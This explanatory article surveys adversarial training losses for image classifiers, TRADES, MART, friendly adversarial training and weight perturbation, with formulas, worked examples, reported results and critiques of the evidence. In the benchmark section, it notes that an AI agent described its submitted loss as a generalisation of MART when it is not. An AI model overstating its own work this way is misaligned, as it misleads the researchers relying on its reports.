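# Adversarial training objectives after TRADES: MART, friendly adversarial training and adversarial weight perturbation

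## What did TRADES optimise, and what could later methods change?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Developers search for harmful changes during training and train the network on the altered inputs. In 2019 a loss function called TRADES improved on the method's previous best results, and in 2020 researchers proposed several further changes to the training objective, including MART, friendly adversarial training (FAT) and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still describes adversarial training as a leading defence.

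### Adversarial examples and the radius ε

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although the model classified the original correctly. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the standard example, in which a network labels a photograph "panda" but labels it "gibbon" once a perturbation too faint to notice is added.

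Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose part of a network takes a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have average size m. Moving every input value by ε in whichever direction raises the sum will raise it by ε·m·n. Images contain many values, so the sum can change a lot even though no single value moves by more than ε.

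Most of the experiments on these methods use CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, each of which takes one of 256 levels. The usual perturbation radius, ε = 8/255, lets an attacker move each number up or down by at most eight levels. (Some papers use 0.031, which is slightly less.) This condition is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation and the norm is its largest absolute entry. *MMA Training* (2018) calls the choice of ε arbitrary and cites evidence that common settings do not always keep the perturbation invisible.

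### Training against the worst case

A classifier's last layer produces a probability for each class. Write p(x) for the whole list of probabilities on input x, and p_y(x) for the probability of the correct class y. Cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, is the negative logarithm of that one probability:

```
CE(p(x), y) = −log p_y(x)
```

The loss is about 0.11 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1.

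Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as the minimisation of a maximum, where θ stands for the network's weights:

```
min over θ of  average over (x, y) of  [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of  CE(p(x + δ), y) ]
```

For each image, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Training alternates between the two steps on each batch, so the perturbations are always computed against the latest weights.

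Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this step:

```
x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇ CE(p(x_now), y)) )
```

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only whether that direction is up or down, α sets the size of the step, and Π brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original image back within that limit. PGD-k means k such steps. For CIFAR-10, the attack started from a random point within the allowed radius and took seven steps of two levels each.

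Madry et al. justified PGD empirically. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find perturbations with much higher loss. Training against a single large gradient step takes less computation, but the networks they trained this way showed no robustness to PGD at the larger radii.

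### The TRADES loss

Clean images do not enter the objective of Mądry and colleagues at all; the network trains only on perturbed ones. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, brought them back by way of a decomposition. Call the robust error the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation produces a wrong answer. For any such input, either the network is already wrong on the clean version, or it is right there but its decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, passes within ε. So

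```
robust error = clean error + boundary error
```

Reducing one of the two parts can increase the other, as Zhang and colleagues showed with a small example. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches each time the input increases by ε. A classifier that reproduces the labels perfectly has a clean error of zero but a robust error of 100%, because an allowed perturbation can always move the input across a decision boundary. A classifier that labels every input positive has no boundary, so its clean and robust errors are both 50%.

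Error counts change in jumps, so gradient methods cannot minimise them directly. Zhang and colleagues replaced the counts with smooth upper bounds. For two classes, they proved that their bound is the tightest that holds for every data distribution and classifier. They have no such proof for the extension to ten classes, which they call a heuristic.

In their general formula one loss function appears in both places. The version in common use, which Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, set beside its rivals, measures the second part with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of how far one list of probabilities q departs from another list p:

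```
KL(p ‖ q) = sum over classes k of  p_k · log(p_k / q_k)
```

It is zero when the lists agree. If a two-class network outputs 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean image, and 0.6 and 0.4 on the perturbed one, the divergence is about 0.23, even though the predicted class has not changed. The TRADES loss for one training image is then

```
CE(p(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of  KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))
```

Cross-entropy on the clean image stands in for the clean error, and the KL term stands in for the boundary error. The KL term contains no label, so it favours consistent predictions across the whole allowed neighbourhood, whether or not they are right. The inner search now maximises this divergence instead of the cross-entropy. At the clean image the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient vanishes, so Zhang and colleagues began the search from a slightly randomised copy of the image.

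The coefficient β, written as 1/λ in the TRADES paper, sets the relative weight of the two errors. The paper reports results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18, a fairly small network, with robust accuracy measured under a 20-step attack. At β = 0.1, robust accuracy was 26.5% and clean accuracy was 91.3%. At β = 1 the figures were 44.7% and 87.0%, and at β = 5 they were 50.6% and 81.7%. Raising β from 1 to 5 therefore increased robust accuracy by about six points and reduced clean accuracy by about five.

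The main comparison used WRN-34-10, a much wider network. With β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy under PGD-20 and 84.9% clean accuracy, compared with 47.0% and 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' model. An entry based on TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, out of roughly 2,000 submissions.

### Three places to intervene

Each weight update in adversarial training depends on a loss formula and on the inputs and weights used to compute the loss. Each of the three later methods changed one of these three things.

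- **The formula.** MART, from Wang and colleagues, strengthens the cross-entropy on perturbed images and gives the KL term more weight on images that the network tends to misclassify.
- **The inputs.** FAT, which *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced, cuts the PGD search short once the current network gets the image wrong.
- **The weights.** AWP, the subject of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), computes the loss at weights shifted slightly in a direction that raises it.

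Because these methods change different parts of training, they can be combined. For instance, the FAT paper includes versions of FAT for both TRADES and MART.

### Robust overfitting and the stopping point

TRADES led the model of Mądry and colleagues by more than nine points, but their training recipes differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the objective alone. Isolating that effect would require the same architecture, data, weight decay, learning-rate schedule and stopping point, the last of which turned out to matter a great deal.

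Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, reran plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 and tracked performance on test images throughout. Robust accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on the perturbed training images kept falling. They called this pattern robust overfitting. Ordinary image classifiers seldom show it, and developers usually train them for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues found the same decline on three other datasets. It was most severe on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 dropped from 37.3% to 14.5%.

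Their remedy was early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the best point in training. Choosing that point fairly requires a validation set of images held out from the training data. With 1,000 images held out, a ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score. They also tried stronger weight penalties and two ways of augmenting the training images, but none on its own beat early stopping.

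The published TRADES result depended on a well-chosen stopping point. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from a best of 55.9% to 49.4%. When they picked the best checkpoint from plain PGD training, it scored 57.7% under PGD-20, slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. (They describe the two networks as identical but give a depth of 28 layers, where Zhang and colleagues give 34. If the depths did differ, plain PGD training had the smaller network.) On this evidence, little or none of TRADES's nine-point lead over plain PGD training came from its loss.

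*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that in CIFAR-10 runs with 20 million extra generated images, the best checkpoint came at the end of training. Without the generated images, it came before epoch 90 of 400. Robust overfitting is thus largely a problem of training on the original 50,000 images, the setting in which MART, FAT and AWP appeared.

### The rest of the recipe

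*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) notes that two benchmarks from 2020 found that PGD training with early stopping matched the gains of almost all earlier improvements, including TRADES. But the TRADES code also stops early, one epoch after its learning-rate cut, so early stopping alone is unlikely to explain why plain PGD training caught up.

In a comparison of the implementations of 21 published methods, total training time ranged from 30 to 300 epochs and batch size from 32 to 256. The methods used three different values for weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each update. TRADES used 2×10⁻⁴ and Rice and colleagues used 5×10⁻⁴. The two also differed in batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. While crafting perturbations, TRADES ran it in evaluation mode, with stored averages, whereas Rice and colleagues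 ran it in training mode, with the statistics of the current batch.

Weight decay affected robustness much more than the switch to evaluation mode did. For plain PGD training on WRN-34-10, raising weight decay from 1×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ increased robust accuracy under PGD-10 from 49.5% to 56.6%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 86%. Across six architectures, switching to evaluation mode added between 0.9 and 1.9 points of clean accuracy and changed robust accuracy by less than 0.6 points either way.

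Their tables also show results for different objectives with the other settings held fixed. The figures below are for WRN-34-10 at ε = 8/255, with batch normalisation in training mode. The last column uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) assembled as a standard test in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

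| Objective | Weight decay | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 2×10⁻⁴ | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| Plain PGD training | 5×10⁻⁴ | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| TRADES | 2×10⁻⁴ | 84.50 | 54.60 | 50.94 |
| TRADES | 5×10⁻⁴ | 84.04 | 57.41 | 53.83 |

At equal weight decay, TRADES beats plain PGD training by roughly two points under AutoAttack but loses about two points of clean accuracy. The TRADES loss therefore seems to improve robustness, though far less than the original comparison suggested. Raising the weight decay adds about three points for either objective, so comparing plain PGD training at the higher value with TRADES at the lower one would rank them the wrong way round. Pang and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so gaps of a point or less are hard to interpret. Many of the gains claimed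 in later papers are not much bigger than that.

### Robust accuracy is an upper estimate

Even with a matched recipe, measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. It is the share of test images on which a particular attack failed, and a failed attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists. Mądry and colleagues found that the same CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of the images correctly under a single gradient step, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.4% for the TRADES model under a 1,000-step attack, and Croce and Hein later measured 53.1% with AutoAttack. A model's true robust accuracy is at or below the lowest such measurement, because the harmful perturbations already found still count and a stronger attack may find more.

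## Does extra weight on misclassified examples make a model more robust?

Plain PGD training and TRADES apply one formula to every training image, including those the network misclassifies before any perturbation. Wang and colleagues questioned this. An adversarial example must, by definition, come from an image that the network classifies correctly, so strictly speaking a misclassified image has none, though training still perturbs it. MART (misclassification aware adversarial training) handles such images differently.

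### The experiment behind MART

The idea came from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at ε = 8/255. The network classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They put the other 13% in one group and an equal number of correctly classified images in a comparison group. They then retrained the same network several times, changing how they treated one group each time, and measured robust accuracy on test images under PGD-20.

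| Change to one group | Effect if the group was misclassified | Effect if the group was correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Robustness fell sharply | Robustness fell slightly |
| One gradient step instead of PGD-10 | Almost none | Robustness tended to fall |
| KL term added to the training loss | Robustness rose clearly | Robustness rose, but less |

"Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples", which introduced MART, plots these results as curves without giving numerical values. It interprets them as showing that misclassified images need some perturbation but its strength hardly matters, while the loss used on them matters a lot. MART therefore keeps the PGD attack unchanged and modifies the outer minimisation.

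The experiment doesn't separate the effect of misclassification from the effect of difficulty. Images that a network misclassifies in its own training set are among the hardest in that set, while the correctly classified group probably contains many easy ones (the paper doesn't explain how they were chosen). Using only correctly classified images with low confidence would have separated the two effects better. This matters less for the method than for its name, because the final loss depends on the network's confidence in the correct class, not on whether the prediction is right.

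### From error counts to a loss

Here h(x) is the class the network predicts for a clean image x, and x̂ is the perturbed version of x. 1[…] equals one if the bracketed statement is true and zero otherwise. The basic quantity for each image is the robust error, 1[h(x̂) ≠ y], where y is the true label.

For misclassified images, Wang and colleagues added a stability term, 1[h(x̂) ≠ h(x)], which counts a change of prediction. They argued that the robust error alone may be too hard to reduce on an image that the network can't classify even without a perturbation. For correctly classified images h(x) equals y, so the stability term would merely count the same error again, and they left it out. The combined risk is

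```
average over (x, y) of  1[h(x̂) ≠ y] + 1[h(x̂) ≠ h(x)] · 1[h(x) ≠ y]
```

As in the derivation of TRADES, each indicator needs a smooth substitute.

For the robust error, 1[h(x̂) ≠ y], MART uses a boosted cross-entropy. The paper abbreviates it to BCE, which elsewhere usually means binary cross-entropy:

```
BCE(p(x̂), y) = −log p_y(x̂) − log(1 − largest p_k(x̂) among wrong classes k)
```

The first part of the boosted loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the perturbed image. The second part grows as the probability of the most likely wrong class approaches one. Wang and colleagues reasoned that perturbed images require a stronger classifier than clean ones do, but they called the formula a simple boost that worked in their experiments and acknowledged that others might work too. One minus the largest wrong probability is never smaller than p_y(x̂), so the second part never exceeds the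 first. With two classes, the parts are equal and the boosted loss is twice the ordinary one.

The KL divergence from the clean output to the perturbed one replaces the stability term, as in TRADES. The last indicator, 1[h(x) ≠ y], becomes 1 − p_y(x), which is close to one when the network gives the correct class little probability and close to zero when it is confident and right. Putting the pieces together gives the MART loss for one image:

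```
BCE(p(x̂), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̂)) · (1 − p_y(x))
```

The coefficient λ plays the part of β in TRADES. To find x̂, PGD maximises the ordinary cross-entropy, as in plain adversarial training.

MART has no cross-entropy term on clean images, which affect the loss only through the KL term and its weight. Training optimises this weight along with the rest of the loss, so the network can lower its loss by giving the correct class more probability on the clean image, even if the KL divergence stays the same. The reduction is proportional to λ times the divergence, so it disappears where the clean and perturbed outputs match.

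### A worked example

In an example with three classes, class 1 is correct, and λ and β are both 5. The network classifies input A correctly with high confidence and misclassifies input B. For simplicity, we assume both methods find the same perturbed outputs.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) |
| Perturbed output | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.85, 0.05) |
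| Boosted cross-entropy | 0.87 | 4.20 |
| KL divergence | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Weight, 1 − p_y(x) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| λ · KL · weight | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| **MART loss** | **0.99** | **4.49** |
| **TRADES loss** | **1.31** | **1.97** |

For input A, the boosted cross-entropy is −log 0.6 − log 0.7, or about 0.87. For input B, it is −log 0.1 − log 0.15, or about 4.20.

The loss on B exceeds the loss on A by 3.50 under MART and by only 0.66 under TRADES. Replacing TRADES's clean cross-entropy with the boosted one accounts for 1.83 of the 2.84 difference. The weight on the KL term accounts for the other 1.01, mainly by reducing the term for A from 1.20 to 0.12, while the term for B falls only from 0.36 to 0.29. Because the weight never exceeds one, MART's KL term is smaller than TRADES's for every image at equal coefficients, and the reduction is smallest for misclassified images.

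Plain PGD training gives losses of 0.51 and 2.30 on the same outputs. The ratio between B and A is then about 4.5, the same as under MART. In this example, at least, MART mostly restores an emphasis on hard images that TRADES had weakened. (The size of a loss is only a rough guide to its effect on the weights, which depends on gradients.)

### Which parts of the loss matter?

Wang and colleagues tested the components of MART's loss by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with λ = 6. Removing either the weight 1 − p_y(x) or the whole KL term markedly reduced robust accuracy under PGD-20. The weight helped throughout training, while the KL term helped mainly after epoch 80, when it limited robust overfitting.

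Using ordinary cross-entropy instead of the boosted version lowered robustness throughout training. Computing the boosted loss on clean images instead of perturbed ones caused severe overfitting late in training. Maximising the KL divergence in the attack, as TRADES does, did not help.

These tests support the boosted cross-entropy better than they support the focus on misclassified images. Removing the weight strengthens the KL term on every image, so some of the resulting drop in robustness might come from a KL term that is too strong overall. Testing a constant weight with the same average would have settled this. Another test applied the weighted KL term to 0%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training images, and robustness rose with the percentage. The paper presents this as evidence for distinguishing misclassified images from the rest, but the images were picked at random, so the test shows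 only that the term helps more when more images receive it.

"Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples", the MART paper, also varied λ, the coefficient on the KL term, from 0.5 to 50. MART was consistently more robust than TRADES and less sensitive to λ. This counts somewhat against the worry that MART's advantage comes from the overall strength of the KL term, although the same λ gives a weaker KL term in MART than in TRADES.

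### Does the KL term reinforce wrong answers?

Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022), in *A3T*, agreed that misclassified images need special treatment but blamed the attack. Raising the loss moves a correctly classified image towards the decision boundary, but it moves a misclassified image further into the wrong region. Fitting such a point requires a large local change to the boundary. A big network can make that change, but it overfits as a result.

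Suppose a linear classifier labels a point positive when its two coordinates add up to more than 1. The point (0.4, 0.5) is positive, but its sum is 0.9, so the classifier labels it negative. With ε = 0.03, the usual attack lowers both coordinates and reduces the sum to 0.84. A3T instead attacks the predicted label, which raises both coordinates and brings the sum to 0.96, closer to the boundary. The classifier then trains on the new point with its correct label. For a linear model with logistic loss, Altinisik and colleagues proved that A3T's perturbed version of a misclassified point is never further from the boundary than the standard one.

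They also criticised MART's KL term, as they did TRADES's, for reinforcing incorrect predictions along with correct ones. Input B is an example. The KL term is smallest when the perturbed output matches the clean one, which gives the wrong class a probability of 0.7. But the perturbed output gives that class 0.85, so moving it towards the clean output would help at first, and the boosted cross-entropy keeps pushing it towards the correct class after that. The objection is stronger when the KL term moves the clean output towards the perturbed one, which also reduces the divergence.

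Altinisik and colleagues conceded that the KL term does some good in MART, because it offsets the hard examples that the attack creates and so prevents worse overfitting. This fits the ablation in which the KL term helped mostly after epoch 80. They reported that A3T generalised better than earlier methods but was only comparably robust, so their results don't show that changing the attack makes a model more robust.

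### The scores reported in 2020

For the main comparison on ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues set λ to 5 and trained every method with the same optimiser settings, including a weight decay of 3.5×10⁻³, seven times the value Rice and colleagues used. They set the TRADES coefficient to 4, rather than the 6 used for the main TRADES result. In the table below, CW is a version of PGD that maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one. MMA is an earlier method that leaves misclassified images unperturbed and adapts the perturbation radius for the others.

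| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Single step (%) | PGD-20 (%) | CW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 84.44 | 61.89 | 47.55 | 45.98 |
| MMA | 84.76 | 62.08 | 48.33 | 45.77 |
| TRADES | 82.90 | 62.82 | 50.25 | 48.29 |
| MART | 83.07 | 65.65 | 55.57 | 54.87 |

On CIFAR-10, MART's accuracy under PGD-20 was 5.3 points higher than that of TRADES, with about the same clean accuracy. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, its lead under PGD-20 was 1.9 points. The MART paper suggests that the lead is larger on CIFAR-10 because more images are misclassified during training, so MART's extra weight applies to more of them.

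MART's lead over TRADES was smaller on the larger WRN-34-10. At the best checkpoint, MART scored 58.56% under PGD-20 and TRADES scored 56.40%. By the end of training, the scores had fallen to 57.39% and 53.16%. About half of MART's final lead of 4.2 points came from its smaller decline late in training, and early stopping would have removed that half.

The plain PGD baseline for MART reached 52.68% at its best checkpoint, while Rice and colleagues got 57.7% with their own recipe. MART's best score is less than one point above their figure. This suggests that the gap of nearly six points between MART and its own baseline overstates what the loss contributes, although the comparison is loose because the recipes differed and the networks may have too.

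A further experiment added 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data, after an ordinary classifier had labelled them. On WRN-28-10, MART reached 65.04% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 63.10% for RST, which trains on such labels with the TRADES loss. MART's clean accuracy was lower, at 86.30% compared with 89.70% for RST. With 100,000 extra images and a different network, MART's robust accuracy was 2.3 points higher than RST's and its clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

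Later reruns have been less favourable to MART. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compares the objectives in the same setup, with early stopping. TRADES improved on plain adversarial training with and without unlabelled images, but MART did not do so consistently. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained with MART and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ scored 45.88% under AutoAttack and 52.12% under PGD-20, the latter three and a half points below the original figure.

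### Checks for gradient masking

Gradient masking can make a defence appear robust because the gradients don't help an attacker find harmful perturbations that exist nearby. Wang and colleagues checked MART for three signs of it.

When gradients are masked, a single large step can lower accuracy more than many small ones, and perturbations made on a different network can beat direct attacks. Neither happened with MART on ResNet-18. Its accuracy was 65.65% under a single step and 55.57% under PGD-20, and it was 82.70% under perturbations made on a separately trained ResNet-50. SPSA, an attack that estimates a useful direction from the model's outputs without using its gradients, did not lower accuracy further than the gradient-based attacks had.

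These results make severe masking unlikely, but the paper's numbers suggest that PGD-20 missed a meaningful share of the harmful perturbations. On WRN-34-10, the best MART checkpoint's accuracy fell from 58.56% under PGD-20 to 54.58% under CW, which uses the same radius but maximises a different loss. TRADES lost slightly more accuracy, so MART kept its lead under CW. Wang and colleagues also released their trained networks, so other researchers can run stronger attacks on them.

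### Later losses that weight examples by difficulty

The weight 1 − p_y(x) is one of many possible measures of difficulty, and AI systems have since proposed others. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 140 tasks, each to improve one component of a machine-learning method. One task was adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes). Agents could rewrite the attack and the loss, while the data, architectures, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and test attacks stayed fixed. They saw the code for the baselines, which included plain PGD training, TRADES, MART and TRADES with AWP, and had at most three test runs.

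Qwen 3.6 Plus, a language model from Alibaba, submitted a loss that it named "Robust Focal TRADES":

```
CE(p(x), y) + w · CE(p(x̂), y) + 6 · w · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x̂)),   with w = 1 − p_y(x̂)
```

The weight now depends on the network's confidence on the perturbed image, not the clean image as in MART, and it also multiplies the cross-entropy on the perturbed image. In the worked example, the loss is about 0.89 for input A and 4.07 for input B, so it emphasises B roughly as much as MART does. The weighting isn't strictly a generalisation of MART, as the agent described it, because no setting of its parameters gives MART back. The loss restores the clean cross-entropy, drops the penalty on the most probable wrong class, and uses TRADES's attack.

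Of the five agents' submissions, this one performed best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and worst on MNIST. The experts who reviewed it concluded that the weighting helps on harder problems and destabilises training on the easy one. How it compares with MART remains unknown, because Lyu and colleagues report scores against the baselines only as averages over whole research areas. On the eight trustworthy learning tasks, which also cover attacks, privacy and unlearning, Qwen 3.6 Plus averaged 31.2 and the best human-designed methods averaged 45.6, on a scale where the worst baseline on each metric scores 0 and the best scores 50.

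GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, averaged 39.4 on the same eight tasks. Its adversarial training loss weights each image by 0.35 + 0.65·d, where d measures difficulty from zero to one. On the clean output, d is the larger of 1 − p_y(x) and a score that rises as the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class shrinks. Images that the network classifies easily keep about a third of the full weight, whereas MART's KL weight can fall to almost zero.

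*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives extreme outliers less weight. It mainly targets probabilistic robustness, which depends on how often random perturbations change the prediction rather than on whether any perturbation can. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with MART among the baselines, it achieved the highest probabilistic robustness on both networks tried. Its accuracy under PGD and CW was slightly lower than that of unweighted adversarial training, as one would expect if the hardest examples matter most for worst-case robustness.

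## Does it help to train on milder attacks or at perturbed weights?

FAT trains on milder attacks than MART does, which is meant to preserve clean accuracy. AWP makes training harder by perturbing the network's weights as well as its inputs.

### The case for milder attacks

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, which introduced FAT, starts from a problem it calls cross-over mixture. Ten PGD steps can move an image well past the decision boundary, into a region where clean images of another class lie. The paper argues that having to separate these mixed classes lowers the network's clean accuracy.

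They illustrated the problem with an eight-layer network and two CIFAR-10 classes, birds and deer. After a warm-up on clean images, they plotted the outputs of the seventh layer in two dimensions. The clean images formed separate clusters. PGD-20 mixed the clusters heavily, while an attack that stopped at the first wrong prediction mixed them much less.

This is weak evidence because the network was warmed up on clean images, which leaves it with hardly any robustness, so a full attack will push most images deep into the other class. The mixing also happens in the network's internal outputs, not in the pixels. A picture of a bird still shows a bird after its pixels change by eight levels. Adversarial training is meant to change those internal outputs.

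FAT replaces the usual inner maximisation with a different search:

```
choose x̂ to minimise  CE(p(x̂), y)
subject to  ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ ε
and         CE(p(x̂), y) − min over k of CE(p(x̂), k) ≥ ρ
```

The last condition requires the network to misclassify x̂ by a margin of at least ρ. With cross-entropy, the predicted class must be at least e^ρ times as probable as the correct one, or about 1.1 times for ρ = 0.1. Among the qualifying inputs, FAT picks the one with the lowest loss. If no allowed perturbation causes a misclassification, FAT uses the one with the highest loss, as ordinary adversarial training does.

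### How PGD-K-τ works

FAT approximates this search with PGD-K-τ, an algorithm that takes at most K PGD steps and checks the network's prediction before each one. Once the prediction is wrong, the algorithm takes τ more steps and stops.

Suppose the network first misclassifies an input after step 3 of 10. With τ = 0 the attack stops there, and with τ = 1 it takes a fourth step. Ordinary PGD, which corresponds to τ = 10, takes all ten. At the paper's step size of 0.007, three steps change a pixel value by at most 0.021, about two thirds of the usual radius. If the network never misclassifies the input, the attack takes all ten steps for any τ.

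FAT's developers treat τ times the step size as an approximation to ρ. The approximation can only be loose, because τ times the step size is a distance in pixel values and ρ is a difference in loss.

Each PGD step needs a backward pass through the network, and these passes take up most of the time in adversarial training. Stopping early saves many of them. The saving shrinks as training goes on, because a more robust network takes more steps to fool. FAT therefore gives the network harder inputs as it improves, without anyone having to set a schedule. Its developers counted passes per image, not hours. (To save time as well, the program has to drop finished images from the batch while the attack continues on the rest.)

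### Does the theory favour friendly inputs?

The FAT paper also derives an upper bound on the robust error. The bound is the average loss on clean images plus the average loss on perturbed ones. If some perturbation can make the model misclassify an image, the second average uses the friendly input's loss plus ρ for that image. Otherwise, it uses the highest loss within the allowed radius. The paper calls this bound tighter than the TRADES bound, which uses the highest loss in both cases.

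The inequality holds, but it doesn't justify choosing friendly inputs over other misclassified ones. It assumes a loss of at least 1 on every misclassified point, which cross-entropy satisfies if its logarithm is to base 2. An image that can be perturbed into a misclassification adds 1 to the count of robust errors, and the loss at any misclassified perturbation of it, friendly or not, is at least that large. The average loss over perturbed images is therefore already an upper bound on the robust error, and adding the clean loss only loosens it.

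A tighter bound also does not necessarily lead to a better network. Replacing the loss on every misclassified point with the constant 1 would make the bound even tighter, but a constant has zero gradient, so the network would learn nothing from those points.

### What FAT gained and what it cost

The main comparison applied FAT to TRADES on WRN-34-10. τ started at 0 and rose by one at epochs 30, 50 and 70 of 85. The test radius was 0.031 throughout, and the TRADES figures come from the TRADES paper.

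| Method | Training radius | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | CW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 | 0.031 | 88.64 | 49.14 | not given |
| FAT for TRADES, β = 1 | 8/255 | 89.94 | 49.70 | 49.35 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 0.031 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 54.47 |
| FAT for TRADES, β = 6 | 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 | 54.29 |
| FAT for TRADES, β = 6 | 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 | 54.36 |

The table doesn't support the FAT paper's conclusion that robustness need not compromise clean accuracy. At β = 6 and a radius of 8/255, FAT gained 1.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.6 points under PGD-20. At 16/255, it gained half a point of robustness and lost half a point of clean accuracy. Raising β from 1 to 6 within FAT still lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points.

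FAT seems to offer a better trade-off, though. Linear interpolation between the two TRADES results gives about 53.2% accuracy under PGD-20 at FAT's clean accuracy of 86.60%, while FAT scored 55.98%. The true TRADES curve probably lies above that line, so FAT's real advantage is likely smaller than 2.7 points.

FAT's best score without TRADES was 49.86% under PGD-20, on the similar WRN-32-10 with a training radius of 16/255. This beat the 45.80% listed for Mądry and colleagues' method, but Rice and colleagues got 53.1% from plain PGD training with early stopping on the much smaller ResNet-18.

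Experiments that trained ResNet-18 at 8/255 with different fixed values of τ show where the trade-off comes from. As τ increased from 0 to 10, clean accuracy fell, while robust accuracy rose at first and levelled off at about τ = 2. Robustness was lowest at τ = 0, which leaves misclassified images unperturbed. Leaving them unperturbed also lowered robustness in MART's motivating experiment. The plateau counts against the part of the diagnosis that says cross-over mixture harms robustness, at least at this radius, because ordinary PGD (τ = 10) did no worse than τ = 2.

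The diagnosis fits the results at larger radii better. Above a training radius of 0.06 (about 15/255), the robust accuracy of plain PGD training dropped sharply, while FAT's held up under PGD attacks. With τ = 3, FAT's accuracy began to decline above 0.09. Under CW attacks, both methods did poorly at radii above about 0.075.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, independently tested FAT's attack on ResNet-18, with at most seven steps and τ fixed throughout. They also tried plain PGD training that left only the misclassified images unperturbed. The figures below are their error rates converted to accuracies.

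| Training attack | Clean accuracy, last epoch (%) | PGD-20, last epoch (%) | PGD-20, early stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD-7 | 79.8 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| PGD-7, misclassified images unperturbed | 81.6 | 39.5 | 45.6 |
| FAT, τ = 0 | 85.3 | 36.2 | 40.6 |
| FAT, τ = 1 | 85.0 | 35.9 | 41.2 |
| FAT, τ = 2 | 83.8 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| FAT, τ = 3 | 82.8 | 38.3 | 48.7 |

With early stopping, τ = 0 lowered robust accuracy by seven points. Leaving only the misclassified images unperturbed lowered it by two, so most of the loss probably came from weaker attacks on images that the network could classify. At τ = 3, FAT scored a point higher than ordinary PGD, but lower under AutoAttack. These scores come from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

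### Flat and sharp weight loss landscapes

AWP instead addresses the gap between robustness on training images and on test images. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs reached 84% robust accuracy on its training images but only 43% on test images.

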